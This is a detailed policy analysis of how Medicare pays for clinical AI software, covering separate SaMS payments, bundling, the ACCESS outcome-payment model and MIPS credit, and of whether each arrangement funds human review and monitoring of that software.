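CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3, 2026. Muoio (2026) describes the rule's most contested policies, which mainly concerned other hospital payments, as moderated but largely intact. Bettelheim reports that Medicare "recognized" SaMS for reimbursement in a payment rule that month, and that officials were still working out how to value some AI services. Bettelheim's report is good evidence that CMS adopted the category, but it doesn't establish that all 21 codes moved, that O1 took effect without a discount, or that the rates stayed as proposed.

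### What a provider must do to be paid

None of these payments requires a hospital or clinic to validate the software locally or monitor it afterwards. Auble's account of the SaMS proposal, which covers the name, the payment groups, laboratory software, the O1 label and the exceptions, mentions no such condition. A hospital that tested the software on 500 of its own patients would receive the same rate as one that used it without any local testing.

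The wording of an individual code can require human review. The code for coronary plaque analysis includes an interpretation and report by a physician or other qualified professional, while the retinal code covers only an automated analysis and report. Both are SaMS codes, so the category doesn't determine whether anyone reviews the case.

In July 2026, CMS proposed one payment for monitoring in its physician rule. Palmer reports that doctors could earn credit towards a performance score, which affects their Medicare payments, by setting up governance and monitoring for their AI tools. They would earn the same credit however often they used a tool, and they would be paid the same fee for each use whether or not they monitored it.

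One part of the SaMS proposal might weaken validation. CMS wanted to move 10 codes for software that analyses laboratory results off the laboratory fee schedule, reasoning that the analysis doesn't need a certified laboratory. Federal laboratory rules, known as CLIA, require a laboratory to verify a test's performance before reporting patients' results. Annie Scrimenti, a consultant who used to direct policy for the Association for Molecular Pathology, asked who would validate the software if a company could run it outside such a laboratory. She told Palmer that these products could end up in a "no-man's-land" between regulators. This gap is only a possibility, because a change in payment doesn't by itself repeal a laboratory's duties. But some of the analyses are expensive, with proposed payments from $401 to $15,000.

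Adding conditions to payment would also have a drawback, because large vendors could absorb the cost of a monitoring requirement more easily than small ones. Abramoff and colleagues worry that an earlier FDA plan for certifying software developers would have created nearly insurmountable hurdles for small, often physician-led start-ups. They still want conditions, including evidence of effectiveness, fairness and value for money, and they say that many of the 692 AI systems the FDA had authorised by late 2023 don't meet them all. Their version of separate payment is therefore stricter than the payments Medicare has introduced, although most of its conditions apply to the product before payment begins, not to each hospital's use of it.

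### Prices that don't follow costs

Medicare's outpatient rates are supposed to reflect what services cost hospitals, which is hard to establish for software. Some hospitals pay vendors per use, and others buy a licence or subscription. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for unlimited use of a program. The cost per scan is $500 if the program analyses 200 scans and $50 if it analyses 2,000. At a Medicare rate of $300, the hospital loses $200 per scan at the lower volume and makes $250 at the higher one. Once it has paid the subscription, each further scan brings in $300 at almost no extra software cost. MedPAC worries that separate payment will lead hospitals to use software more than patients need.

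Per-use charges don't solve this. If a vendor knows Medicare pays $300, it can charge $290, and CMS will then find that the software costs hospitals about $290. Discoveries in Health Policy points out that a per-click fee can look like a cost, a royalty, an incentive to use the software more, or all three. CMS raised concerns about such arrangements in the July proposal, and Auble advises vendors and hospitals to assess theirs carefully because of the fraud and abuse risks.

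Industry replies in part that the data are bad and need time to improve. AdvaMed says that hospitals misreport or leave out software costs, and that the resulting swings in Medicare's rates confuse buyers and discourage innovation. It argues that five years of stable payment would let hospitals adopt the software and CMS collect better data. Aditi Joshi, a digital health consultant, similarly told Palmer that the New Technology groups let CMS pay for software "without pretending it fits a resource-based model it clearly doesn't". This is a reasonable case for a temporary rate, but a freeze would keep a starting price that was too high or too low in place for five years, which is a long time for software.

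AdvaMed also wants CMS to consider how a program affects a patient's care when setting payment, instead of looking mainly at the resources used. That would avoid the problem of measuring costs, but it would require evidence of how much patients benefit. Abramoff and colleagues suggest using the market price. Medicare pays for many drugs that doctors administer at the average sales price plus a percentage, and it could pay for AI the same way. With a 6% markup, a clinic would keep $1.80 on a $30 program and $3.60 on a $60 one, so it would have some reason to prefer the more expensive program. Abramoff and colleagues concede that overuse would remain a risk.

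Payment based on costs could in principle cover oversight, because the Medicare rate would eventually rise if every hospital included validation and monitoring in the costs it reported for the software. But the rate is the same for all hospitals, so a hospital that stopped monitoring would save money and still receive nearly the same payment.

Joshi told Palmer that clinical algorithms rarely work alone and usually accompany a scan or test that the hospital already bills for. Fleisher doubts that Medicare can keep adding payments for them, and interprets CMS's statements as making clear "that we can't afford to pay for each of these separately".

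## The case for folding AI into existing payments

MedPAC, like Fleisher, doubts that Medicare should pay for each algorithm separately. It wants Medicare to pay hospitals one amount for a whole service and let them buy any software out of it. In its 2024 chapter on medical software, MedPAC argued that separate payment undermines these bundled payments, weakens the pressure to keep prices down, can lead to overuse, and moves costs from hospitals to Medicare, patients and taxpayers. MedPAC (2025) repeated the argument in a letter to CMS, asking the agency to bundle software with the related service "as long as beneficiaries' access is not adversely affected".

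Suppose two programs measure scarring of the liver equally well, but one costs $40 and the other $60. A hospital that buys the program out of a fixed payment keeps $20 more by choosing the cheaper one. If Medicare instead pays a separate rate that covers either program, the hospital has less reason to choose the cheaper one, and the developers have less reason to cut their prices.

### Overuse when another use costs almost nothing

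Parikh and Helmchen (2022) argue in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* that AI is more prone to overuse than most medical devices because each extra use costs little. An MRI scanner can handle only so many patients a day, but a program that analyses the scans has no comparable limit. A program can also produce a result without a clinician asking for one.

They define a payment as encouraging overuse when it exceeds the value of the benefit to the patient plus the value of the clinician's saved time. Suppose a program saves $5 of a doctor's time and is worth $100 to a high-risk patient but $10 to a low-risk one. If Medicare pays $50 per use, it gets good value for the high-risk patient and loses $35 on the low-risk one, but the hospital earns $50 either way.

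Parikh and Helmchen also expect the cost of each use to fall as computing gets cheaper. If a use costs $20 today and $5 in three years, the margin at a constant rate of $30 grows from $10 to $25. The five-year rate guarantee that AdvaMed wants would therefore make overuse more profitable over time, unless vendors raised their prices to take the difference.

The best evidence that separate payment can inflate spending comes from skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Medicare's spending on them rose from $250 million in 2019 to $10 billion in 2024. According to MedPAC, nearly all the growth occurred in doctors' offices and similar settings, where Medicare paid separately for most products at the average sales price plus 6%. Hospital outpatient departments had to buy the same kind of product out of the payment for the wound procedure, and spending there did not grow significantly.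 Abramoff and colleagues suggested the same formula, average sales price plus 6%, for AI.

The comparison with skin substitutes doesn't show that AI would follow the same path. The skin-substitute formula rewards choosing a more expensive product, but under CMS's outpatient rates for software, a hospital can earn more from a given program only by using it more often or paying less for it.

Early figures for software show little sign of a surge. MedPAC counted seven programs that Medicare paid for separately in outpatient departments in 2022. One of them, HeartFlow, estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan. Hospitals used it 8,665 times, at a cost of $8.4 million. Two others had fewer than 100 uses, and four had none. Inpatient use of Viz.ai's stroke software was much higher, with about 98,000 uses and $72.4 million in add-on payments. These figures are four years old,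 and low use doesn't prove that each use was worthwhile. But on this evidence, overuse of clinical AI is still a forecast, and Parikh and Helmchen themselves wrote that it might take years to find out whether it would happen.

### What a hospital buys from a fixed payment

One alternative Parikh and Helmchen consider is to pay nothing extra for AI. A hospital would then install a tool only if it saved money or brought in other revenue, for example by shortening stays or preventing complications. They think hospitals may judge a tool's value better than insurers can, and respond faster to new ones.

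A hospital that spends its own money can also bargain over results. Parikh and Helmchen cite a cardiac device maker that offered rebates of up to 45% if a patient needed another procedure after the implant. An AI vendor could offer a similar rebate if its program failed to reduce complications. The hospital would have to count complications to claim the rebate, so such a contract could pay for some monitoring.

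But a program can make money for a hospital without benefiting patients. Parikh and Helmchen list earlier diagnosis that leads to more procedures as one way a program could pay for itself. Under fee-for-service, a hospital could profit from a program that found many harmless abnormalities, even if the program earned no fee, because the hospital could bill for the follow-up tests. Bundling the software removes the incentive to run it for its own fee, but not the incentive to run it for the follow-up billing.

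A fixed payment can also lead a hospital to reject a useful tool. Parikh and Helmchen describe systems that help doctors review patients' records and may cut review time by 20%. Patients may wait less as a result, but the hospital may not save money for some time. Parikh and Helmchen warn that paying too little for a new technology can discourage its use, as happened with telemedicine, and conclude that going without separate payment is unlikely to work for all AI devices.

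The bundled payment also has to be large enough to cover the AI. In 2022, when hospitals used LiverMultiScan, a liver-assessment program, with a new MRI scan, CMS bundled payment for the program into payment for the scan. CMS began paying for it separately in 2023, after finding that programs of this kind cost more than the scans they accompanied. A hospital can't cover a $950 program with a payment designed for a cheaper scan. CMS can raise the bundled payment once the program's cost appears in hospitals' claims, but some hospitals would first have to use the program at a loss.

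### Oversight inside the bundle

Suppose a hospital receives $400 for a scan that costs it $300, leaving $100. These figures and those that follow are invented. A program costing $30 per scan would save $45 of staff time. The hospital would also need to pay $10 per scan for someone to check the program's output and $8 per scan for a team to monitor its performance.

| What the hospital buys | What it keeps per scan |
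|---|---|
| No program | $100 |
| Program, case review and monitoring | $97 |
| Program and monitoring | $107 |
| Program and case review | $105 |
| Program alone | $115 |

A hospital that counts the whole cost at the outset will not buy the program, because it would lose $3 per scan. An advantage of bundling is that the hospital has no reason to install software that isn't worth the cost of checking. If Medicare paid a separate $60 for the program, the hospital would keep $157 with full oversight and would install it.

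But a hospital may approve the program because it saves $15 and consider oversight later. By then, the software, the reviewer and the monitoring team are all paid for out of the same $400. If managers have to cut spending, removing the program would slow the department down immediately, and staff would complain. Ending case review would save $10, but clinicians would probably notice the missing check. Ending monitoring would save only $8, and patients and doctors would see no difference the next day, but it would also stop the reports that could have shown the program getting worse. Managers may therefore cut monitoring first, even though doing so saves the least.

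This pressure doesn't affect every reviewer. A radiologist usually bills separately for interpreting a hospital scan, but the bundled payment has to cover checks by the hospital's own nurses, technicians and analysts. The hospital would also have to pay for a second reading that no fee covers.

### When the cost of an error arrives later

Under capitation, unlike under a hospital bundle, whoever receives the payment bears the cost of errors that appear after the scan or stay is over. Suppose software that estimates the cancer risk of lung nodules misses a cancer in one patient in 1,000, and the late diagnosis adds $60,000 to the cost of treatment, an average of $60 per scan. The hospital that did the scan is paid the same amount for it either way, and under fee-for-service it can also bill for the cancer treatment two years later. An insurer on capitation bears the full $60, or $42 if 30%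 of the patients have moved to another insurer by then. With that turnover, a $10 review that caught half of these errors would save the insurer $21 per scan in treatment costs, but would save the hospital nothing apart from any liability.

MedPAC thinks capitation may work better than paying for each use of software, to the extent that insurers and providers consider whether a tool improves patients' outcomes and the delivery of care as a whole. Capitation's effect on oversight depends largely on whether the organisation that receives the fixed payment also runs the software. A health system that does both can pay for the $10 review and keep the savings. An insurer that pays an independent hospital per scan would have to persuade the hospital to do the review, probably by paying for it.

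### Fixed payment and slow adoption

PHTI reports that organisations with fixed-payment contracts were slow to adopt useful technology. It cites a national survey of 276 organisations with accountable care contracts, in which only a third had adopted digital technology for what PHTI calls "a high-priority, pervasive chronic condition". This suggests that fixed payment rewards useful technology less strongly than its supporters hope.

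Miller-Rosales, Morden and colleagues (2023), in *Provision of Digital Health Technologies for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment*, found that 34% of the organisations they studied used at least one of three kinds of technology for opioid use disorder. Remote mental health therapy and tracking was the most common (27%), followed by virtual peer support (15%) and digital support for cognitive behavioural therapy (9%). Organisations that already had conventional addiction services were more likely to use the technology, which suggests that it added to those services instead of replacing them.

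The survey is weak evidence about clinical AI. None of the three categories is AI as such, and addiction treatment has its own shortages of staff and services. All the organisations had accountable care contracts, so the 34% can't show whether those contracts helped or hindered adoption. Many such contracts leave fee-for-service in place and add a bonus or penalty for total spending, which is a weaker incentive than capitation. The survey does show that such a contract isn't enough to make most organisations adopt a technology.

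PHTI's workshop offers some plausible reasons. Redesigning care for only the few patients under fixed payment (capitation) may be impractical. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients are under capitation, and a program replaces one visit per patient. The clinic saves the cost of a visit for each of those patients but loses a billable visit for each of the others. It is also hard to tell which tool produced a saving when patients receive many kinds of care at once, so a clinic may struggle to justify any one tool.

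Mass General Brigham, a non-profit health system in Massachusetts, had similar difficulties with a remote programme for high blood pressure. Patients measured their blood pressure at home, and unlicensed staff followed an algorithm under pharmacists' supervision. PHTI reports promising results but says the programme was hard to expand, partly because it required investment and had no sustainable source of payment. The programme needed funding for the pharmacists' supervision, among other things.

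A fixed payment covers an AI tool's costs only gradually, which presumably suits organisations with cash to spend upfront. According to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026), large for-profit chains such as HCA and Tenet can invest in AI faster than non-profit hospitals.

### The pull of administrative software

Health systems have prioritised AI for administrative tasks because it brings more reliable financial benefits, according to *Paying for AI in U.S. Health Care* (Loud and Sandalow, 2026), from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Bettelheim, who reports the finding, links it to complaints that Medicare's payment rules are too narrow. On that reading, it favours separate payment for clinical tools.

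Jain and colleagues explain how hospitals earn a return on administrative AI such as coding programs, which read clinical notes and suggest billing codes. The vendor may charge a base fee plus a share of the extra revenue. A hospital can measure that revenue within months, but a program that prevents heart failure may take years to show a benefit, and the savings may go to an insurer.

Even when payment is bundled, software that finds a more serious diagnosis in a patient's notes can raise what a hospital is paid for an inpatient stay. Jain and colleagues warn of a similar problem in Medicare Advantage, where coding tools may make patients look sicker than they are. A hospital has a strong reason to check its software for missed revenue, but less reason to check for codes that overstate a patient's illness, unless it fears an audit.

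Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, told a health technology conference on September 23, 2026, that AI would be inflationary in the short term because it would "turbocharge the ability of the current billing systems to work more effectively". Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*, reports that he considered the long-term savings worth the initial increase in costs. His warning supports the case against fee-for-service more than the case for bundling clinical software. If AI helps a hospital bill for more scans, Medicare will spend more whether or not the payment for each scan includes the program that analyses it.

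In Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Hossein Estiri of Harvard Medical School predicts that the excitement about administrative AI will fade and that health systems will turn instead to tools that improve patients' lives. That may happen, but he doesn't say who would pay for them.

### Replies from supporters of separate payment

Supporters of separate payment reply that the problem now is too little use. In *Toward a science of scaling medical artificial intelligence*, published in Medical Economics, Abramoff argues that insurance claims show too many patients lack access to trusted, validated AI. Jain and colleagues, who worry about overuse, cite supporting evidence that only two of more than 500 FDA-cleared devices had more than 10,000 paid claims over four years. But claims miss software that hospitals use without billing for it, so actual use is higher.

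Supporters of separate fees also deny that such fees have to reward volume alone. Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, propose working out the value and cost of each AI service with patients, providers, insurers and developers, and paying for it at a "consistent and sustainable level". *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a response to Parikh and Helmchen, evaluates a fee based on a diagnostic tool's added clinical value. It finds that the fee could cost insurers nothing overall, or even save them money, once they count later benefits. This is encouraging, but it depends on those benefits appearing in ordinary clinics. A fee based on the average patient's benefit would still pay for uses that help a particular patient very little.

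The two sides are closer on how to pay for new products. In *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues (2022) think per-use rates can work for early AI products and that other payment models may be possible later. Parikh and Helmchen suggest temporary add-on payments, like those Medicare already makes for inpatients, and then moving the cost into the bundled payment if the tool has become part of standard care.

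In an August 2026 letter, MedPAC (2026) supported CMS's proposal for interim SaMS payments in 2027. It expects separating software from other services to help CMS see what the software costs hospitals. In the letter, MedPAC didn't repeat the previous year's request to bundle software, but it did ask CMS to consider evidence about patients' outcomes when designing a lasting payment method. In 2024, MedPAC had suggested that Medicare could cover tools with unclear evidence on the condition that patients joined an approved study or providers collected more data.

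A temporary fee followed by a bundle would make the first few years important for oversight, because CMS would set the bundled payment largely from what hospitals had reported spending. If few hospitals paid for monitoring while the separate fee lasted, the bundle would include almost nothing for it.

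## The case for paying for patients' results

Medicare has to work out what software costs whether it pays for the software separately or in a bundle. CMS's leaders and PHTI would rather have Medicare pay for improvements in patients' health, at a price that falls over time. Providers would then decide how to divide the work between people and software.

Participants at PHTI's May 2026 workshop settled on three principles for such payments. A payment should be "deflationary", meaning it lowers the long-term cost of caring for a population without making results worse. It should depend on results, with safeguards against overuse such as withholding part of the money. It should also start high enough to attract early users, then fall as use grows and evidence accumulates. PHTI has since made payment part of a broader plan that also covers evidence, coverage and care delivery, according to *PHTI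 Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026).

CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gives the agency's own reasons. Fee-for-service codes pay for particular activities, but software can support a patient continuously and remotely. CMS could loosen the time requirements in those codes, but it fears that costs would then rise sharply, for much the same reason that Parikh and Helmchen expect overuse. Contracts that share savings make it hard to credit a saving to one tool, and CMS is also concerned that a large insurer using them may pick a single vendor for each condition.

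### Who takes part in ACCESS

ACCESS is CMS's main test of paying for results. It is voluntary, covers the whole country, and runs from July 5, 2026 to June 30, 2036. More than 150 organisations were taking part at launch, according to PHTI. Any organisation that can bill under the physician fee schedule may apply, except laboratories and suppliers of medical equipment. Patients must be in traditional Medicare, not Medicare Advantage, and they decide whether to enrol. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, a small share of those who try to enrol may be randomly assigned to a control group, which keeps all regular Medicare services.

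The programme began with four clinical tracks. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the annual rates and targets until the end of 2027.

| Track | Qualifying conditions | First year | Follow-on year | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or two of: abnormal blood fats, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Systolic blood pressure below 130 mm Hg, or 15 mm Hg lower than at the start |
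| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease, or disease of narrowed arteries | $420 | $210 | For diabetes, long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) below 7.5%, or one percentage point lower |
| Musculoskeletal | Pain lasting more than three months | $180 | None | For lower back pain, a disability score 8 points lower out of 100 |
| Behavioural health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 | For a patient who starts with marked depression, a score 5 points lower on a standard questionnaire |

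The follow-on rate applies when a provider continues with a patient, or when a new patient's condition is already well controlled. The patient ordinarily pays 20% of each rate, but the provider may waive that share.

CMS plans to add conditions to ACCESS in 2027, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorder and tobacco cessation (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Adding substance use disorder might help apps like reSET, which Medicare generally didn't cover, because a provider could buy such an app with its ACCESS payment without waiting for Medicare to create a category for it. CMS also wants other insurers to pay in a similar way (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). PHTI reports that health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to do so by 2028.

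### What a provider must achieve and report

CMS withholds half of Medicare's share of the payment until the patient's 12 months are over. For a first-year patient in the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, Medicare's share is $288, so the provider receives $144 during the year. CMS's wording implies payments of $24 a month until they total $144. ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* instead describes CMS as withholding half of each monthly payment, which would mean $12 a month all year.

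A provider can keep the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all their required targets. Suppose a patient in the early track starts with a systolic blood pressure of 160 and a body mass index of 34. If the patient's blood pressure falls to 125 but their weight stays the same, CMS counts the patient as a failure, because the track also requires a 5% weight loss for someone with that body mass index. Patients who drop out of contact count as failures too. CMS can make a further deduction if too many of a provider's patients get substitute care for the same condition elsewhere.

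The provider must report each patient's starting measurements within 60 days of enrolment, send updates about every three months, and submit final results within 60 days of the end of the year. The quarterly values don't affect payment, although missing a report can. A provider can report success up to 90 days early in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks and up to 180 days early in the other two. The success still counts if the patient then gets worse. The provider must keep delivering care to collect its remaining monthly payments, but it has less financial reason to look closely at that patient.

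McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points to doubts about the strict reporting and about flat payments that don't rise for sicker patients. On the second concern, CMS says it measures improvement from each patient's own starting point, so a provider has less reason to avoid patients whose blood pressure is far from healthy.

ACCESS requires some human involvement. Each organisation must appoint a Medicare-enrolled physician as medical director to oversee care and compliance. Clinicians who deliver or supervise care must be appropriately licensed, and any software that counts as a medical device must comply with FDA rules. In a presentation on the programme, CMS describes its goal as care that is "clinician guided, accountable, and coordinated". But CMS doesn't require a particular type or intensity of contact with patients beyond what is clinically appropriate. Clinicians may lead care with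 help from AI, or software may deliver treatment under a clinician's supervision.

### TEMPO

TEMPO, a linked FDA pilot for digital health devices, gives manufacturers some regulatory flexibility in exchange for collecting data on how their devices perform in ordinary use. Rock Health's *CMS math* describes TEMPO as a route for these devices into ACCESS.

To reach patients, the manufacturer must therefore pay for some monitoring, which partly solves the problem of fifty clinics each waiting for another to pay. How much this helps depends on what data the manufacturers collect. Average blood pressure across all users might show that a device works in general but hide a fault that affects only one provider's patients. The flexibility presumably also lets some devices reach patients with less evidence than the FDA would otherwise want, so the later data have to make up for weaker initial checks.

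### Ten minutes a month

Rock Health interprets the ACCESS rates as a push for "automation over heavy clinician involvement". It says CMS reportedly studied the business models of about 100 companies before setting the rates. PHTI also thinks the low rates give new companies a strong incentive to use highly automated tools.

The rates for the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track allow a rough test of this claim. Ten minutes of a clinician's time each month is two hours a year. If a physician costs $200 an hour and a nurse $60, those two hours cost $400 for a physician or $120 for a nurse.

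| What the provider receives for one patient | Amount | Share taken by a physician | Share taken by a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full first-year payment | $360 | 111% | 33% |
| Full first-year payment, without the patient's share | $288 | 139% | 42% |
| First-year payment, without the patient's share or the withheld half | $144 | 278% | 83% |
| Full follow-on payment | $180 | 222% | 67% |

A provider can't afford ten minutes of a physician's time per patient each month, even if it receives every dollar available. It could afford the same amount of a nurse's time in the first year, but in the follow-on year that would leave only $60 for software, reporting, the medical director and everything else. On these figures, Rock Health and PHTI are right that the rates discourage routine contact with physicians.

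But a provider could afford to have physicians handle the difficult cases. If the software refers one patient in ten for a ten-minute review each month, the average cost is $40 per patient per year, or 11% of the full first-year payment. The software could refer the wrong patients, though, and no physician would review those it mistakenly left out.

The size of the payment also matters less than it seems, because under any fixed payment a provider that drops $400 of physician time saves $400, whether Medicare pays $360 or $1,000. A low rate mainly affects who can take part, since a practice that relies on physicians would lose money while a company built around software might not. Neither PHTI nor Rock Health gives figures on how the organisations in ACCESS are staffed, so their claim is a reasonable prediction from the prices, not a finding about what providers have done.

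Billing restrictions may also keep conventional practices out. PHTI says participants can't receive any other payments for their enrolled patients. ArentFox Schiff describes a narrower rule, under which participants generally can't bill separately for overlapping care management of the same condition. Under either rule, a practice that joined would give up some income it can earn now.

If prices fall as PHTI hopes, human review will become harder to afford, because software may get cheaper but nursing time probably won't. The $120 of nursing time that takes a third of a $360 payment would take half of a $240 one. The workshop's participants also wanted fair pay for clinicians who supervise AI and check its quality. That will be hard to provide as prices fall unless each clinician supervises more patients.

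Medicare does pay for one kind of review in ACCESS, but it pays a clinician outside the ACCESS organisation. CMS's *ACCESS Co-Management Payment (CMP) Billing Guidance* sets a $30 fee for reviewing an update on the patient and doing at least one related task, such as changing the follow-up plan or recording disagreement with the ACCESS provider's recommendations. The work must take at least five minutes. In the early track, $30 is as much as the ACCESS provider can earn for a month of care. The fee could buy a second opinion from someone who doesn't stand to lose the withheld money. However, the outside clinician works from the ACCESS provider's update, which may not show an error the provider hasn't noticed.

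### The November roadmap

Bettelheim describes an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI that CMS published in November 2026. In it, CMS proposes outcome payments for AI-enabled chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. CMS also envisages working with states to test other forms of payment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. CMS told Bettelheim that the roadmap is meant to give direction on future payment, so none of these proposals is a payment rule yet.

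The administration also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care, where PHTI thinks paying for outcomes is harder because patients may have several conditions and see several providers. It is easier for high blood pressure because the condition has an accepted measure and effective treatments.

The roadmap calls for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness. CMS argues that regulators should weigh the risks of AI against the delays, uneven quality and avoidable errors that patients already face. PHTI's participants likewise wanted to compare AI with the care that people would otherwise have received, rather than with an ideal.

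This standard can be easy to meet where current care is poor. Fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control, according to PHTI. Suppose the figure is 25% for some group of patients, an autonomous program would raise it to 40%, and adding a clinician's review to the program would raise it to 45%. Both versions would be better than current care, so the standard gives a provider no reason to pay for the review.

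There is still a decent case for accepting the weaker, unsupervised program. If clinicians have time to review only 1,000 patients, the supervised program brings 200 more people's blood pressure under control. If the unsupervised one can treat 10,000, it brings 1,500 more under control. This case assumes that the unsupervised program causes no other harm that a clinician would have caught, and that clinicians' time is the real limit. If a provider could have reviewed all 10,000 patients but chose not to, review would have brought another 500 people's blood pressure under control.

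CMS intends to start with lower-risk uses of AI and allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it, without requiring anyone to adopt AI. This plan fits with PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), which divides clinical AI into four levels, from assistive to fully autonomous. The paper places most commercial products in the lower two levels and argues that realising AI's full value requires progress towards the upper two.

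The roadmap acknowledges the risks of invented outputs, biased algorithms, and privacy and security weaknesses, and calls for managing them actively. Analysts at the firm Bourne Partners were more specific, writing that greater autonomy will depend on staged deployment, human oversight and continuing performance monitoring. Bettelheim's account doesn't mention any payment for these measures.

CMS would need good data to decide when to give a program more autonomy, but officials want to limit reporting. At a technology industry event, one federal official said "we don't want to build a whole quality industrial complex around reporting", according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. She wanted only the reporting needed to show that the technology worked and wasn't causing harm. Others at the event disagreed about whether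 a clinician should stay involved in every decision.

### Would providers keep the useful reviews?

Paying for outcomes could make case review a pure cost, as bundled payment can, because an ACCESS provider receives the same monthly amount with or without a review.

Supporters can reply that a provider will keep the reviews that improve results and drop the rest, which is what Medicare should want. If a nurse phones a patient and learns that they have stopped taking their tablets, the call may help the patient reach the blood pressure target. ACCESS gives the provider a reason to pay for such calls rather than for a physician to sign every unchanged prescription.

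This is a good reply in principle, but ACCESS weakens it by applying the 50% threshold to the whole organisation. Suppose a provider has 1,000 first-year patients in the early track, and CMS withholds $144,000. A review programme costing $20,000 would help 30 more patients meet all their targets. The provider avoids a deduction from the withheld money if the programme raises the number of successful patients from 480 to 510, but earns nothing extra if the number rises from 600 to 630. A provider with 600 successes could drop a review that helps 80 patients and still receive the full amount.

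The requirement to meet every target creates a similar gap. Once a patient has no realistic chance of losing enough weight, they can't count as a success, even if a review improves their blood pressure.

Providers have other reasons to do better than the threshold. CMS plans to publish each provider's risk-adjusted results, and patients may switch providers after 90 days. A provider with a 63% success rate might therefore attract more patients than one with 60%. It's unclear how many patients or referring doctors will look at the figures.

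Outcome payment could help monitoring more than it helps case review. An ACCESS provider already has to collect blood pressure readings from its patients in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, so it can track the software's performance at little extra cost. If the share of patients on target fell from 58% to 49% after a software update, the provider would have the data to notice the drop and a financial reason to investigate it.

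The first patients enrolled in July 2026, so their final results may not all arrive until September 2027. The control group should then help CMS judge whether ACCESS improved patients' health or saved money. To judge whether human review contributed, CMS would also need to know how much reviewing each provider did, because each provider chooses its own mix of staff and software.

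## The case for paying for oversight itself

Paying for outcomes lets each provider decide how much review its patients' results require. Radiologists' organisations would rather have Medicare pay for checking AI as work in its own right. A related view is that fees should stay as they are but be withheld from providers that skip the checking. Under either approach, a provider loses money if it drops an oversight step.

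### Checking as unpaid work

In a February letter to the federal health department, the ACR (2026) wrote that radiologists often spend additional time reviewing and validating AI outputs, so AI often adds to their work in the short term. Medicare typically treats the software as a practice expense or includes it in an existing code, and neither approach pays for that time. The ACR represents the physicians who would be paid for the extra time, and its letter gives no measurements of it.

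Medicare currently assumes that radiologists are getting faster. ACR's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026) explains that CMS cut work units by 2.5% in 2026 for services that aren't billed by time, and will apply such an "efficiency adjustment" every three years. For a scan with one work unit, worth $33.40, the cut is about 84 cents. If the radiologist also spends 30 seconds checking the software's output, that costs another $1.67 at $200 an hour.

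The Radiology Business Management Association (RBMA) says payment formulas leave out the costs of licensing, integration, validation, cybersecurity and compliance, according to a Reed Smith article whose author had a minor part in drafting the association's statement. The RBMA wants permanent add-on payments, or new relative value units, for "validated AI use" that demonstrably improves accuracy or patients' results or lowers later costs. If a vendor's trial counts as validation, a practice could collect the add-on without testing the AI on its own patients.

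The ACR doesn't want a billing code for every tool, because AI programs are often specific to one kind of scan and one part of the body, and separate codes would fragment the code set. In response to a White House request, it said that payment should cover governance, continuous monitoring and staff training, and that the money for AI can't come out of the existing physician fee schedule.

That last demand matters because the schedule must stay budget-neutral. Suppose Medicare paid $5 for checking the AI output on each of 50 million scans a year. The total, $250 million, would be about 0.27% of the schedule's 2024 payments. Offsetting it would cut the 2027 conversion factor of $32.63 by about nine cents, so doctors who never use AI would help pay for the checking.

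Since 2019, AMA policy has been that payment for clinical AI must depend on clinical validation and high-quality evidence. That policy mostly concerns the product. The AMA also expects physicians to review the performance of Level III autonomous software, but that expectation comes with no payment.

### Credit in Medicare's performance programme

Medicare already gives some credit for overseeing AI. The Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) raises or lowers a clinician's Medicare fees according to a score out of 100. Of those points, 15 are for "improvement activities" that clinicians choose from a list.

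CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Final Rule* (2025) added "Patient Safety in Use of Artificial Intelligence" to the list for 2026, with effects on payment in 2028. A practice adds a field for harms, near misses and other events attributable to AI to its safety reporting system. When someone reports an event, the practice documents how it will find the cause and prevent a repeat. The activity covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, not only FDA-authorised devices.

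MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34* lists the evidence a practice must keep: proof that the new field exists, a protocol for identifying harms linked to AI, and a protocol for preventing them in future. The protocols should "ideally" cover near misses, but this is not required. A practice could produce all three documents even if it recorded no events all year.

This monitoring is limited because it depends on someone noticing an error. If the retinal program clears a patient who has early disease, the clinic has nothing to report until another examination finds the disease, perhaps years later and elsewhere. The field is better suited to visible failures, such as a result attached to the wrong patient.

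The second activity, "Clinician Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Improve Patient Care", is one of six that CMS finalised on November 4, 2026, for use from 2027, according to MDinteractive (2026), which sells MIPS reporting services. The July proposal described clinicians who "establish policies for evaluating and monitoring AI tools", but it also allowed them to qualify by helping to develop or refine such tools. *CMS proposes a MIPS activity for AI governance* (2026), from the medical coding website HCC Buddy, quotes CMS's examples, which include AI-written notes "with clinician review". Another example, using AI to summarise medical literature, doesn't mention review.

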